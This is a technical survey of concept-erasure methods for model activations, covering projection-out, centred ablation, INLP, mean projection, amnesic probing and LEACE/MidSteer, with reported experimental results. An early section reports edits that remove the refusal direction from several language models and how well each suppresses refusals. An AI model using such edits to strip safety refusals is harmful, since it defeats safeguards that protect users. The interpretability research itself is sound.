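$$\text{new scores} = \tau\,\big(\text{old scores} - \sqrt{D}\;\kappa\,f\big), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c}{\lVert a \rVert}.$$

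Here $f$ is a fixed list with one number per token, showing how strongly the direction raises or lowers that token's score. The factor $\tau$ is positive and multiplies every score equally, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest. The edit therefore subtracts the same list every time, scaled by $\kappa$, the cosine between the activation and the direction. This formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's reply on 96.1% of prompts.

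Since $\kappa$ is a cosine, it measures from zero, while last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction far from zero. Dang and Ngo also used refusal as their main test case, comparing requests that models normally refuse with ordinary instructions. These are the average values of $\kappa$ before the edit:

| Model | With the behaviour | Neutral level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | −0.02 |
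| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Zero is close to neutral only in Qwen. In Llama 3.2 3B, projection-out stopped about halfway to the neutral level, and 86% of the edited model's replies to the test requests still opened with a refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, projection-out moved the average by almost three times the gap between the two groups, and half of the replies collapsed into repetition.

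Besides a negative neutral level, a weak effect can also come from a concept direction that points partly along the offset shared by the two groups. That part does little to separate the groups, and because the direction has length 1, it leaves less of the direction to separate them.

Collapse occurs when the subtracted list swamps the model's own preferences, so that the same few tokens win at every step. Dang and Ngo measure this with a collapse index,

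$$\beta = \frac{\sqrt{D}\;\lvert\kappa\rvert\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_{\text{scores}}},$$

where the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of $f$ and of the original scores across the vocabulary. They tried three edits on eight models, each with six samples of calibration prompts, for 144 combinations. The index averaged above 1 in six of them, all of which were projection-out on Gemma 2 9B, and those six had an average collapse rate of 49.8%. The other 138 had an index of 0.90 or less and an average collapse rate of 0.6%. Since only one model crossed the line, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.90 and 1.03.

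Automatic judges can badly misclassify this kind of failure. On the same collapsed Gemma outputs, one standard safety classifier labelled 1.7% as harmful and another 98.3%.

#### Changing the direction instead of the origin

The affine edit keeps the concept direction and moves the zero point. Centred ablation keeps the zero point and changes the direction. If $m$ is the average direction of neutral activations, scaled to length 1, the new direction is

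$$u_c = \frac{u - (u \cdot m)\,m}{\lVert u - (u \cdot m)\,m \rVert}.$$

The engineer then projects out $u_c$ as usual, which sets the coefficient along $u_c$ to zero. Zero is now about the average for neutral activations, because they cluster around $m$ and $u_c$ is orthogonal to $m$.

In the earlier example, flattering replies average (4, 3), plain ones average (1, 3), and the direction between them is (1, 0). Projection-out moves both averages to (0, 3). The affine edit moves the flattering average to (1, 3) and leaves the plain one unchanged. Centred ablation uses the direction (0.95, −0.32), perpendicular to the plain average, so it leaves that average unchanged and moves the flattering one to (1.3, 3.9). Since (1.3, 3.9) is 1.3 times (1, 3), the model's final rescaling makes the two points identical.

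Centring cut the collapse rate in Gemma 2 9B from 50% to 1%, and the share of replies in Llama 3.2 3B that still opened with a refusal from 86% to 19%. Dang and Ngo also measured the share of answers to harmless prompts that each edit substantially changed. In the four models where the concept direction overlapped most with $m$, this share was 12 to 40 percentage points lower with centred ablation than with projection-out. In the other four, the two edits differed by at most 5 points.

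Centred ablation has a weaker effect on the target than the affine edit at the same layer, but it usually disturbs other behaviour less. If $\omega$ is the size of the overlap, $\lvert u \cdot m \rvert$, the affine edit's average effect should be $1/\sqrt{1-\omega^2}$ times as large, which is 13% larger at the highest overlap measured (0.47). In the three models with the most overlap, however, the share of harmless answers it rewrote was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with centred ablation. A judge model rated most rewrites from every edit no worse than the originals, but for the affine edit on Gemma 2 9B it rated the original better 28% of the time and the rewrite better 4.5%.

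The affine edit falls short partly because the neutral level varies within a text. Dang and Ngo measured the level at the last token of the prompt, then used that value for every token the model generated. When they measured it again on generated text in Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the edit's average effect on target inputs to its effect on neutral text rose from 3.2 to 14.8. Centred ablation reached a ratio of 28.3 without a second measurement.

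#### Predicting the result in advance

An engineer can compute the overlap $\omega$ and the collapse index from stored activations before the edited model generates anything. A third diagnostic is the share of target inputs on which projection-out changes the model's most likely next token. Across the eight models, $\omega$ correlated almost perfectly with the number of harmless answers that centring preserved (a rank correlation of 0.98). The share of changed tokens was 46% and 8% in the two models where centring greatly strengthened the edit, and at least 68% in the rest. Dang and Ngo also recorded predictions for five models before running them, and four were right. Eight models is a small sample, though, and the formula holds only at the last layer, for a model that always outputs its top-scoring token. Marshall and colleagues edited near the middle of the network, where later layers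 respond to the change and no such formula exists.

Dang and Ngo also tried choosing the direction that best separates the two groups. They used linear discriminant analysis, which, like a probe, discounts directions that vary widely within each group. In Gemma 2 9B, the resulting direction ranked a target input above a neutral one 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the difference in means. But projecting it out was the least effective option in their comparison of detection and erasure methods, and barely changed Gemma's behaviour. The tokens the direction raised and lowered had little to do with refusal.

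Centring did much less for behaviour that is spread across a whole text. Dang and Ngo ran the same procedure on stories about happy, sad, angry and frightened characters. A single projection changed the share of stories that a judge assigned to the target emotion by only 2.9 points on average. Tripling the strength of centred ablation, which reverses each coefficient and doubles its size, removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary but lowered the share judged to show that emotion by only 19 points. It also rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated prompts. For anger, the direction mostly tracked the closing punctuation of shouted dialogue, and when the edit suppressed that punctuation, the stories expressed anger in the narration instead.

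## Repeated projection (INLP) and the damage it does

A network may carry the same concept along several directions, so projecting out one of them may not remove it. Concept erasure has the stricter goal that no predictor in a given class can predict the concept from the edited activations. For several years the usual tool was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats until new probes fail to predict the concept.

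### From one gender direction to many

Early work used word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) named their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, after an analogy produced by arithmetic on one such embedding. They computed the difference between the two words in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and took the direction that accounted for most of the variation among those differences as the gender direction. They then projected it out of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled each result to length 1.

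A second step adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word like "babysit" ended up equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather". "Male" and "female" both had coefficients on the female side of zero and would otherwise have received identical embeddings, so Bolukbasi and colleagues centred each pair first.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an indirect bias between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of this indirect structure survives the edit. They clustered the edited embeddings of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words without labels. The two clusters matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier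 trained on 1,000 edited words recovered the lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, down from 98% before the edit.

Deleting one coefficient out of 300 barely changes the distances between most pairs of words, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

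### The algorithm

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, kept the labels that the gender direction provides and dropped the assumption that one direction holds all the information. INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations, and scale its weights to length 1 to get $u_1$.
2. Project $u_1$ out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and project out its direction $u_2$.
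4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

Each new probe learns from activations that have no component along the earlier directions, so its own direction is orthogonal to all of them. After $n$ rounds on a concept with two values, the whole edit is

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a \cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

Orthogonality also prevents a later round from disturbing the zeros that earlier rounds produced, a problem that arose with the two overlapping flattery directions. But each round removes one dimension, or up to $k$ dimensions for a concept with $k$ values, because the probe has a separate set of weights for each value.

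The stopping rule and the number of rounds vary between papers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings and 300 on activations from BERT, an early language model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) stops once probe accuracy falls below 10%, which took no more than three rounds. Some concepts remain detectable after many more rounds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied 32 rounds to a signal for whether a model's answer was correct, and probes in the five models still scored between 0.58 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A method that searches directly for the most damaging projection brought all five to about 0.5.

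INLP worked on word embeddings as Ravfogel and colleagues intended. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found disappeared. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy, but INLP is designed to defeat only linear predictors.

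INLP did more damage when the concept was correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to erase the author's race from the activations of a classifier that judged the sentiment of tweets. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one racial group, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss may be acceptable, because the original classifier may have used race as a shortcut, but the figures alone can't show how much came from losing the shortcut and how much from losing information about sentiment.

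### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, separated the two by training each classifier only on examples where the concept had a single value, so it couldn't learn to rely on the concept. They then froze the classifier, ran INLP on the activations it received, and measured its accuracy after each round. A perfect erasure method would have left that accuracy unchanged.

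Kumar and colleagues did this on four datasets. In one, the task was to detect contradictions between two sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The last was synthetic, and its task was to detect number words, with sentence length as the concept. They also varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed in INLP's training data.

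On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) no matter how often the two labels agreed, though it fell sooner when they agreed more often. The contradiction classifier also fell to chance unless the two labels were completely unrelated, and the tweet classifiers' accuracy dropped below 60%.

For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, the first encoding a person's profession and the second encoding gender, and a frozen classifier chooses between two professions by the sign of the first number. The ideal gender probe would be (0, 1). But if most people in one profession are women in the training data, the probe may tilt to (0.6, 0.8).

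| Activation | Coefficient along the probe | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) |

These two people have the same profession and differ only in gender. Before the edit, the classifier treats them alike. After one round, it puts them in different professions, so an edit meant to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on it. A second round removes the only direction left and turns both activations into (0, 0).

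Stopping early can therefore do more harm than not editing at all. A common rule is to stop when accuracy on the main task begins to drop. On the synthetic data, with labels that agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any editing.

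Kumar and colleagues prove that a concept classifier can tilt toward the task's features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. A classifier trained to leave the widest gap between two groups will also use the task's features if they help to separate the examples nearest the boundary. The proof assumes neatly separated features, but the experiments with real text don't. The frozen classifier is also the right test for anyone editing a finished language model, because the model's later layers won't be retrained to suit the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues, by contrast, retrained the last layer of their classifiers after erasing the concept.

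Correlated tasks aren't the only source of bad probe directions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by linear regression. They described each activation by its position along the uncorrelated axes on which the data vary. The probe's weight on any one axis is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between position on that axis and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the axis, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, an axis along which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance.

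Emneby and colleagues tested probe directions for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's coefficient along the probe direction with another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for the swap itself. INLP usually trains classifiers, often with a penalty, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that a weakly penalised round can project out a dimension without removing anything the model relies on.

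### One projection instead of many

As the penalty in that formula grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone. For a concept with two values, those covariances point along the difference in means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reached the same direction through a different argument in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They noted that a probe trained for the widest gap between the groups depends mostly on examples near the boundary rather than on the bulk of each group. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the difference-in-means direction with a single projection.

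On the word embeddings from the INLP experiments, a single mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, which took INLP 14 rounds. Mean projection also changed the rest of the embedding less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP. The small neural network still recovered gender 81.6% of the time, so the embeddings retained gender information that no linear classifier could use.

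Two results seemed to favour INLP, the longer procedure, over mean projection. After 35 rounds of INLP, the embedding's correlation with human ratings of word similarity in the SimLex-999 dataset rose from 0.373 to 0.489, which Ravfogel and colleagues had counted as an improvement in quality. Mean projection raised it only to 0.385. INLP also did better on two of three tests for stereotyped associations between names and topics. The extra rounds may have been removing subtler traces of gender.

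Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked this by replacing the extra rounds with random projections, choosing directions in proportion to how much the data varied along them. They repeated each version 500 times.

| Edit | Mean correlation with SimLex-999 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
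| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |

Removing random directions, chosen without regard to gender, produced most of the gain by itself and nearly all of it after a targeted first step. INLP's score also rose mainly between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the linear classifier was already close to guessing. The later rounds therefore improved the score by discarding dimensions, regardless of what those dimensions encoded.

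Mean projection also has the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified. If most of the women in a dataset are nurses, the difference between the mean activations for women and men partly reflects nursing. One remedy is to hold the task label fixed. Using a set of short biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate difference in means within each of 28 professions and projected out all 28 directions. The accuracy of predicting professions from BERT activations was 75.2% after this edit, compared with 74.7% after 300 rounds of INLP and about 81% before either edit. INLP narrowed the gap between men and women somewhat more. The 28 projections reduced accuracy almost as much as the 300 rounds of INLP, so the number of dimensions removed can't explain all of the damage in this case.

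### Amnesic probing

Erasure can also test what a model uses. A probe may detect grammatical properties in an activation even if nothing later in the network depends on them. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing such a property with INLP and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If it does, the model presumably needed the property.

The inference fails if the edit also removes other information, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes an equal number of random directions, which should reduce performance less than the targeted edit does. The second gives the edited model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its output step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop.

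In Elazar and colleagues' main set-up, BERT predicted words correctly 94.1% of the time. Erasing detailed part-of-speech labels lowered this to 12.3%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Erasing the markers for where phrases begin did not reduce accuracy, although a probe could read them well. Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT's word prediction relied on parts of speech but not, at that point in the network, on phrase boundaries.

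Kumar and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the inference that a model uses a concept if removing it hurts performance. Their classifiers never used the concept and still collapsed after its removal, so amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that they depended on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists among the technique's assumptions that a sufficiently precise erasure method exists.

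In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiments for three grammatical properties. In their version, mean projection removes one direction per label.

| Property and method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after as many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations, INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
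| Grammatical relations, mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad parts of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP targeted, so the INLP results no longer show that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection passed the same random-direction control every time. LEACE, which has since replaced INLP in much of this work, also passed it.

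The random control probably removed more information than INLP did, even though both removed the same number of directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and 765 random directions span almost the whole space. INLP's directions overlap, because the probe's weights for different labels are partly redundant. In a companion test where BERT had to fill in hidden words, INLP's 738 directions for grammatical relations removed only 425 dimensions. Still, a fair control isn't possible for an edit that needs 765 directions.

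Restoring the correct labels after mean projection brought accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties. Restoring them after INLP brought it to only 87.1% for grammatical relations and 92.2% for detailed parts of speech, so INLP had removed something besides the labels.

The re-test is consistent with Elazar and colleagues' broad claim, since BERT does seem to use grammar when it predicts words, but the effect is smaller. Erasing grammatical relations with mean projection lowers accuracy by about 15 points, rather than 85 or more. INLP can also be unstable, because the number of rounds depends partly on how each probe is initialized. For detailed parts of speech, INLP removed 765 directions instead of the original 585, which was enough to lower the random control's accuracy from 56.5% to 4.9% and reverse the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs on one old model,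 but differences of this size are unlikely to be noise.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that still cite INLP without mentioning either alternative. Two of INLP's inventors now treat it as a baseline. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) add a further erasure step that keeps activations close to ones the model produces naturally, and they report less leftover information when they apply this step after INLP.

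### Whether repeated projection overshoots

INLP sets coefficients to zero and never reverses them, although some researchers have flipped signs within the subspace it finds. Even without sign flips, INLP can reverse the result of a behavioural measure. One of the three association tests compares how close male and female names are to words for science and the arts. A positive score indicates the usual stereotype, and zero means no difference. The score was 0.110 after mean projection and −0.310 after 35 rounds of INLP, which links female names with science.

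On that measure, INLP overshot. Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw the sharp drop between the 20th and 25th rounds, long after linear classifiers had stopped detecting gender, so the drop probably reflects the loss of unrelated dimensions. The test uses only eight words per set, and Ravfogel and colleagues' own version gave a p-value of 0.761, so shuffling the words at random would often produce a reversal of this kind.

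van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, report a different sort of surprise. They trained a small recurrent language model on Wikipedia text and applied INLP to its word embeddings, then scored four occupations that leaned female, such as "nurse", and four that leaned male, such as "engineer". One round greatly reduced the average female bias and increased the average male bias. Both fell after a few more rounds.

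They attribute this to the model storing the two genders differently. One number in the embedding mostly marked female words, while information about male words was spread across the rest. The first round removed the concentrated signal but left most of the information about male words.

This is better described as uneven removal. It doesn't count as overshoot because the female-leaning words moved towards neutral, and the male-leaning words, which were on the male side from the start, moved further out. A developer who checked only "nurse" would miss this as easily as overshoot. The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. After one round, every word has a coefficient of exactly zero along the removed direction, so the new scores must come from a newly fitted direction and aren't on the same scale as the old ones.

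The change in the embeddings didn't carry over to the model's behaviour, either. Van der Wal and colleagues compared sentences such as "A nurse is playing the guitar" with versions about a man or a woman. The first round reduced male bias more than female bias, which they couldn't satisfactorily explain. Three rounds gave the best compromise, with much less bias and almost no rise in perplexity. The model's predictions began to deteriorate from the fourth round on.

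## Least-change erasure (LEACE) and its limits

INLP keeps deleting directions until probes fail, and many of those directions have little to do with the concept. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces this loop with a formula. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the exact condition under which linear predictors fail and the smallest edit that meets it. For a concept with two values, the edit removes one dimension. For part-of-speech labels with 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the labels better than always guessing the most common one.

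### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, the usual training loss for probes.

Let the label $z$ be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let $p$ be the share of examples with it. The covariance between activation and label is then

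$$s = \mathrm{Cov}(a, z) = p(1-p)\,(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}).$$

This covariance is the difference between the two group means multiplied by a constant, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. Belrose and colleagues prove that zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness.

To see why, suppose both groups have the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so its average output is the same for both groups. With a convex loss, replacing each group's outputs with their average never raises the expected loss. Always predicting that average therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor. If the average activations differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to a constant predictor can lower its cross-entropy loss.

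Mean projection also makes the averages coincide, so it achieves linear guardedness too, but usually with a larger edit than necessary.

LEACE's guarantee applies to a linear probe's loss, but not to its accuracy. Suppose three examples with the concept have coefficients of −1, −1 and 2, and three without it have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so a fully trained linear probe outputs a constant. The rule "negative means the concept is present" still classifies four of the six correctly.

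### The formula

LEACE changes an activation $a$ to

$$a' = a - W^{+} P\, W\,(a - \mu).$$

The terms work from right to left:

- $a - \mu$ is the activation's deviation from the overall average $\mu$.
- $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the whitening matrix, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It rescales the data so that they vary equally and independently along every axis.
- $P$ projects the whitened deviation onto the direction $Ws$, the whitened version of the concept covariance. With several labels, it projects onto the space that their directions span.
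- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. (The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which also works if the activations don't vary at all along some axes.)

Subtracting the result from $a$ removes the part of the deviation that covaries with the label. For a single yes-or-no concept, and a $\Sigma$ with an ordinary inverse, the formula simplifies to

$$a' = a - g(a)\,s, \qquad g(a) = \frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}.$$

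So LEACE uses two directions. It subtracts along $s$, which points along the difference in means, but the amount it subtracts depends on the activation's component along $\Sigma^{-1}s$, the direction used in linear discriminant analysis. Projection-out uses the difference in means both as the direction to subtract along and to determine the amount.

LEACE moves both group averages to the overall average, so the result depends on how common the trait is. In the earlier example, where flattering replies average 5 and plain replies average 3, both averages move to 4 if half the replies are flattering, but to 3.2 if only a tenth are. LEACE therefore moves both averages close to the neutral level when the trait is rare in the data used to fit it.

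### A worked example

Take activations with two numbers, a mean of zero, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = (0.5,\ 0).$$

Each number has a variance of 2, and the two tend to rise and fall together. Only the first covaries with the concept. If half the examples show the concept, the group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

The inverse of $\Sigma$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, which gives $g(a) = 2x_1 - x_2$. LEACE subtracts $g(a)\,s = (x_1 - x_2/2,\ 0)$, so

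$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; (x_2/2,\ x_2).$$

LEACE moves the point (3, 2) to (1, 2). It replaces the contaminated coordinate $x_1$ with $x_2/2$, the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from the clean coordinate $x_2$. The expected squared change is the variance of $x_1 - x_2/2$, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Projection-out sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$, with an expected squared change of 2, which is larger than LEACE's. An orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point on a given line, but guardedness only fixes which direction the edit must delete, not the line on which the points land. LEACE uses the line that minimizes the expected squared change. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same edit is also optimal if some axes count for more than others.

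LEACE can change activations that projection-out leaves unchanged. It can also lengthen an activation, which projection-out never does. The point (0, 2) has a coefficient of zero along the concept direction, but LEACE moves it to (1, 2), increasing its length from 2 to about 2.24.

An even smaller edit is possible if each example's label is known. Subtracting (1, 0) from the examples with the concept and adding it to the others also makes the averages equal, with a squared change of 1. Labels are not available when the model is deployed, so LEACE has to compute its edit from the activation alone.

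### Reversing or replacing a concept

Gaintseva and colleagues, in *MidSteer*, extended the theory from erasing a concept to reversing it. They looked for the affine edit that flips the sign of the covariance between activation and label while changing the activations as little as possible. The solution, LEACE-Switch, doubles the LEACE correction:

$$a' = a - 2\,g(a)\,s.$$

The table compares the four edits on the worked example.

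| Edit | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | (3, 2) becomes | Covariance with the label | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$ | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Projection-out | $(0,\ x_2)$ | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE-Switch | $(x_2 - x_1,\ x_2)$ | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | 6 |
| Reflection | $(-x_1,\ x_2)$ | (−3, 2) | (−0.5, 0) | 8 |

Projection-out and reflection along the difference in means always produce the same covariance as their LEACE counterparts. Projection-out is also the least-change eraser for standardised data (mean zero and $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix), and Gaintseva and colleagues prove that reflection is the least-change reversal under the same condition. For such data, whitening does nothing, and $g(a)\,s$ becomes $(a \cdot u)\,u$, the ordinary component along the concept direction. Real activations rarely meet that condition, so the theorems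 don't show that projection-out and reflection make the least change in practice.

LEACE-Switch assumes that the label splits the whole dataset into two groups, and it moves both. It reflects the group averages about the overall average, so they trade places only if the groups are the same size. When the groups are unequal, the edit can overshoot. If a tenth of the replies are flattering, for example, the flattering average goes from 5 to 1.4 and the plain average from 3 to 3.4. The covariance has reversed exactly, as required, but the flattering average is now 1.6 below the neutral level of 3.

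#### MidSteer

The full MidSteer method handles a source concept and a separate target concept, such as horses and motorcycles, which needn't cover the dataset between them. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their labels, it requires

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a', z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(a, z_2).$$

After the edit, activations covary with the horse label as they originally covaried with the motorcycle label. For one pair of concepts, the least-change solution is

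$$a' = a + g_1(a)\,(s_2 - s_1),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two concept covariances and $g_1$ is the earlier $g$ computed for the source. In the worked example, a target covariance of (0, 0.25) would send (3, 2) to (1, 3). Setting $s_2$ to zero gives LEACE, and setting it to $-s_1$ gives LEACE-Switch. The method needs $s_1$ to be nonzero, so it can't be used at a layer where the source concept leaves no linear trace.

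Gaintseva and colleagues tested the edits on the image generator SDXL by turning horses into motorcycles. They scored the images with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption, and used a distance called FID to measure how much the edit changed a set of images overall.

| Edit | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | Change in motorcycle images (FID) |
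|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 |

In images, reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all replaced horses, but only MidSteer left motorcycles alone when the prompt asked for them. Similarly, when asked for a story about a motorcycle, Qwen 2.5 14B with reflection wrote about "an old stallion named Max". Whitening also reduced unwanted changes to some other concepts. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer, which use whitening, changed pictures of cows less (FID 25.2 and 23.9) than reflection did (42.7), but reflection changed pictures of legislators the least.

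### Changed covariance and changed behaviour

A developer who erases flattery usually wants fewer flattering replies, but the LEACE theorem guarantees only that a linear predictor cannot recover the flattery label from the edited layer. The model's later layers are nonlinear and were not trained on the edited activations. They may also respond to something that only correlates with flattery in the examples.

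The *MidSteer* experiments on toxic text show how much the two goals can differ. Gaintseva and colleagues edited two language models to switch "toxicity" to "helpfulness", then used a classifier to score the toxicity of the models' continuations of provocative prompts. A strength setting multiplies the correction, and the MidSteer theorem holds only at a strength of 1. At that setting, average toxicity rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.388 in Llama 2-7B-Chat and from 0.265 to 0.283 in Qwen 2.5 14B. LEACE-Switch at its own theoretical setting left the scores at 0.371 and 0.268.

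With MidSteer, toxicity in Llama fell only at higher strengths, to 0.343 at 2, 0.309 at 3 and 0.281 at 5. All of these strengths overshoot the covariance target, the last by a wide margin. The model's helpfulness score stayed at about 0.117 throughout, even though helpfulness was the target concept. In Qwen, a strength of 5 lowered toxicity only to 0.256. MidSteer still did better than reflection in Llama. At a strength of 5, reflection left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the average score for expressing four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while MidSteer kept that score at 8.48.

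Erasure can also change behaviour too much. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so they fitted the edits in order from first layer to last. They measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | Orthogonal projection |
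|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech, and that using orthogonal projection alone would have exaggerated this reliance. LEACE may still exaggerate it. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token scores 2.66 on the Pythia data, and the scrubbed Pythia 6.9B scored worse. Losing grammatical information shouldn't by itself make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the drop in performance probably came from later layers receiving activations unlike any in training.

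Because LEACE can lengthen activations, scrubbing also made their length grow without limit at particular layers in some models, until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Any blend of two edits that guard a concept also guards it, so the fix kept the guarantee. Their future work includes testing whether scrubbing a narrower concept changes behaviour as expected.

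### Erased embeddings on unrelated tasks

LEACE has worked better when no later layers depend on the edited activations. Search engines and clustering tools often represent each document by a single embedding and compare embeddings directly. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from its embedding, since this information can dominate the comparisons. They searched summaries of Swiss court cases for the French or German counterpart of each document. With one multilingual embedding model, the correct match ranked first 18% of the time before erasure and 75% after.

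To check for damage elsewhere, they fitted one eraser to congressional bills and newspaper articles and another to two sources of Supreme Court summaries, then tested both erasers with two embedding models on unrelated benchmarks. Average performance did not fall on legal or news retrieval, and scores on eight tests of sentence similarity stayed level or rose very slightly. Removing the main axis of variation instead, without using the labels, sharply lowered scores on these benchmarks.

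With two sources, LEACE deletes one dimension out of several hundred, so the lack of damage isn't surprising. But erasure did not always help. Erasing the source of English news articles did not improve retrieval when the data came from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which erasing language from multilingual search gave mixed results.

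### Nonlinear predictors

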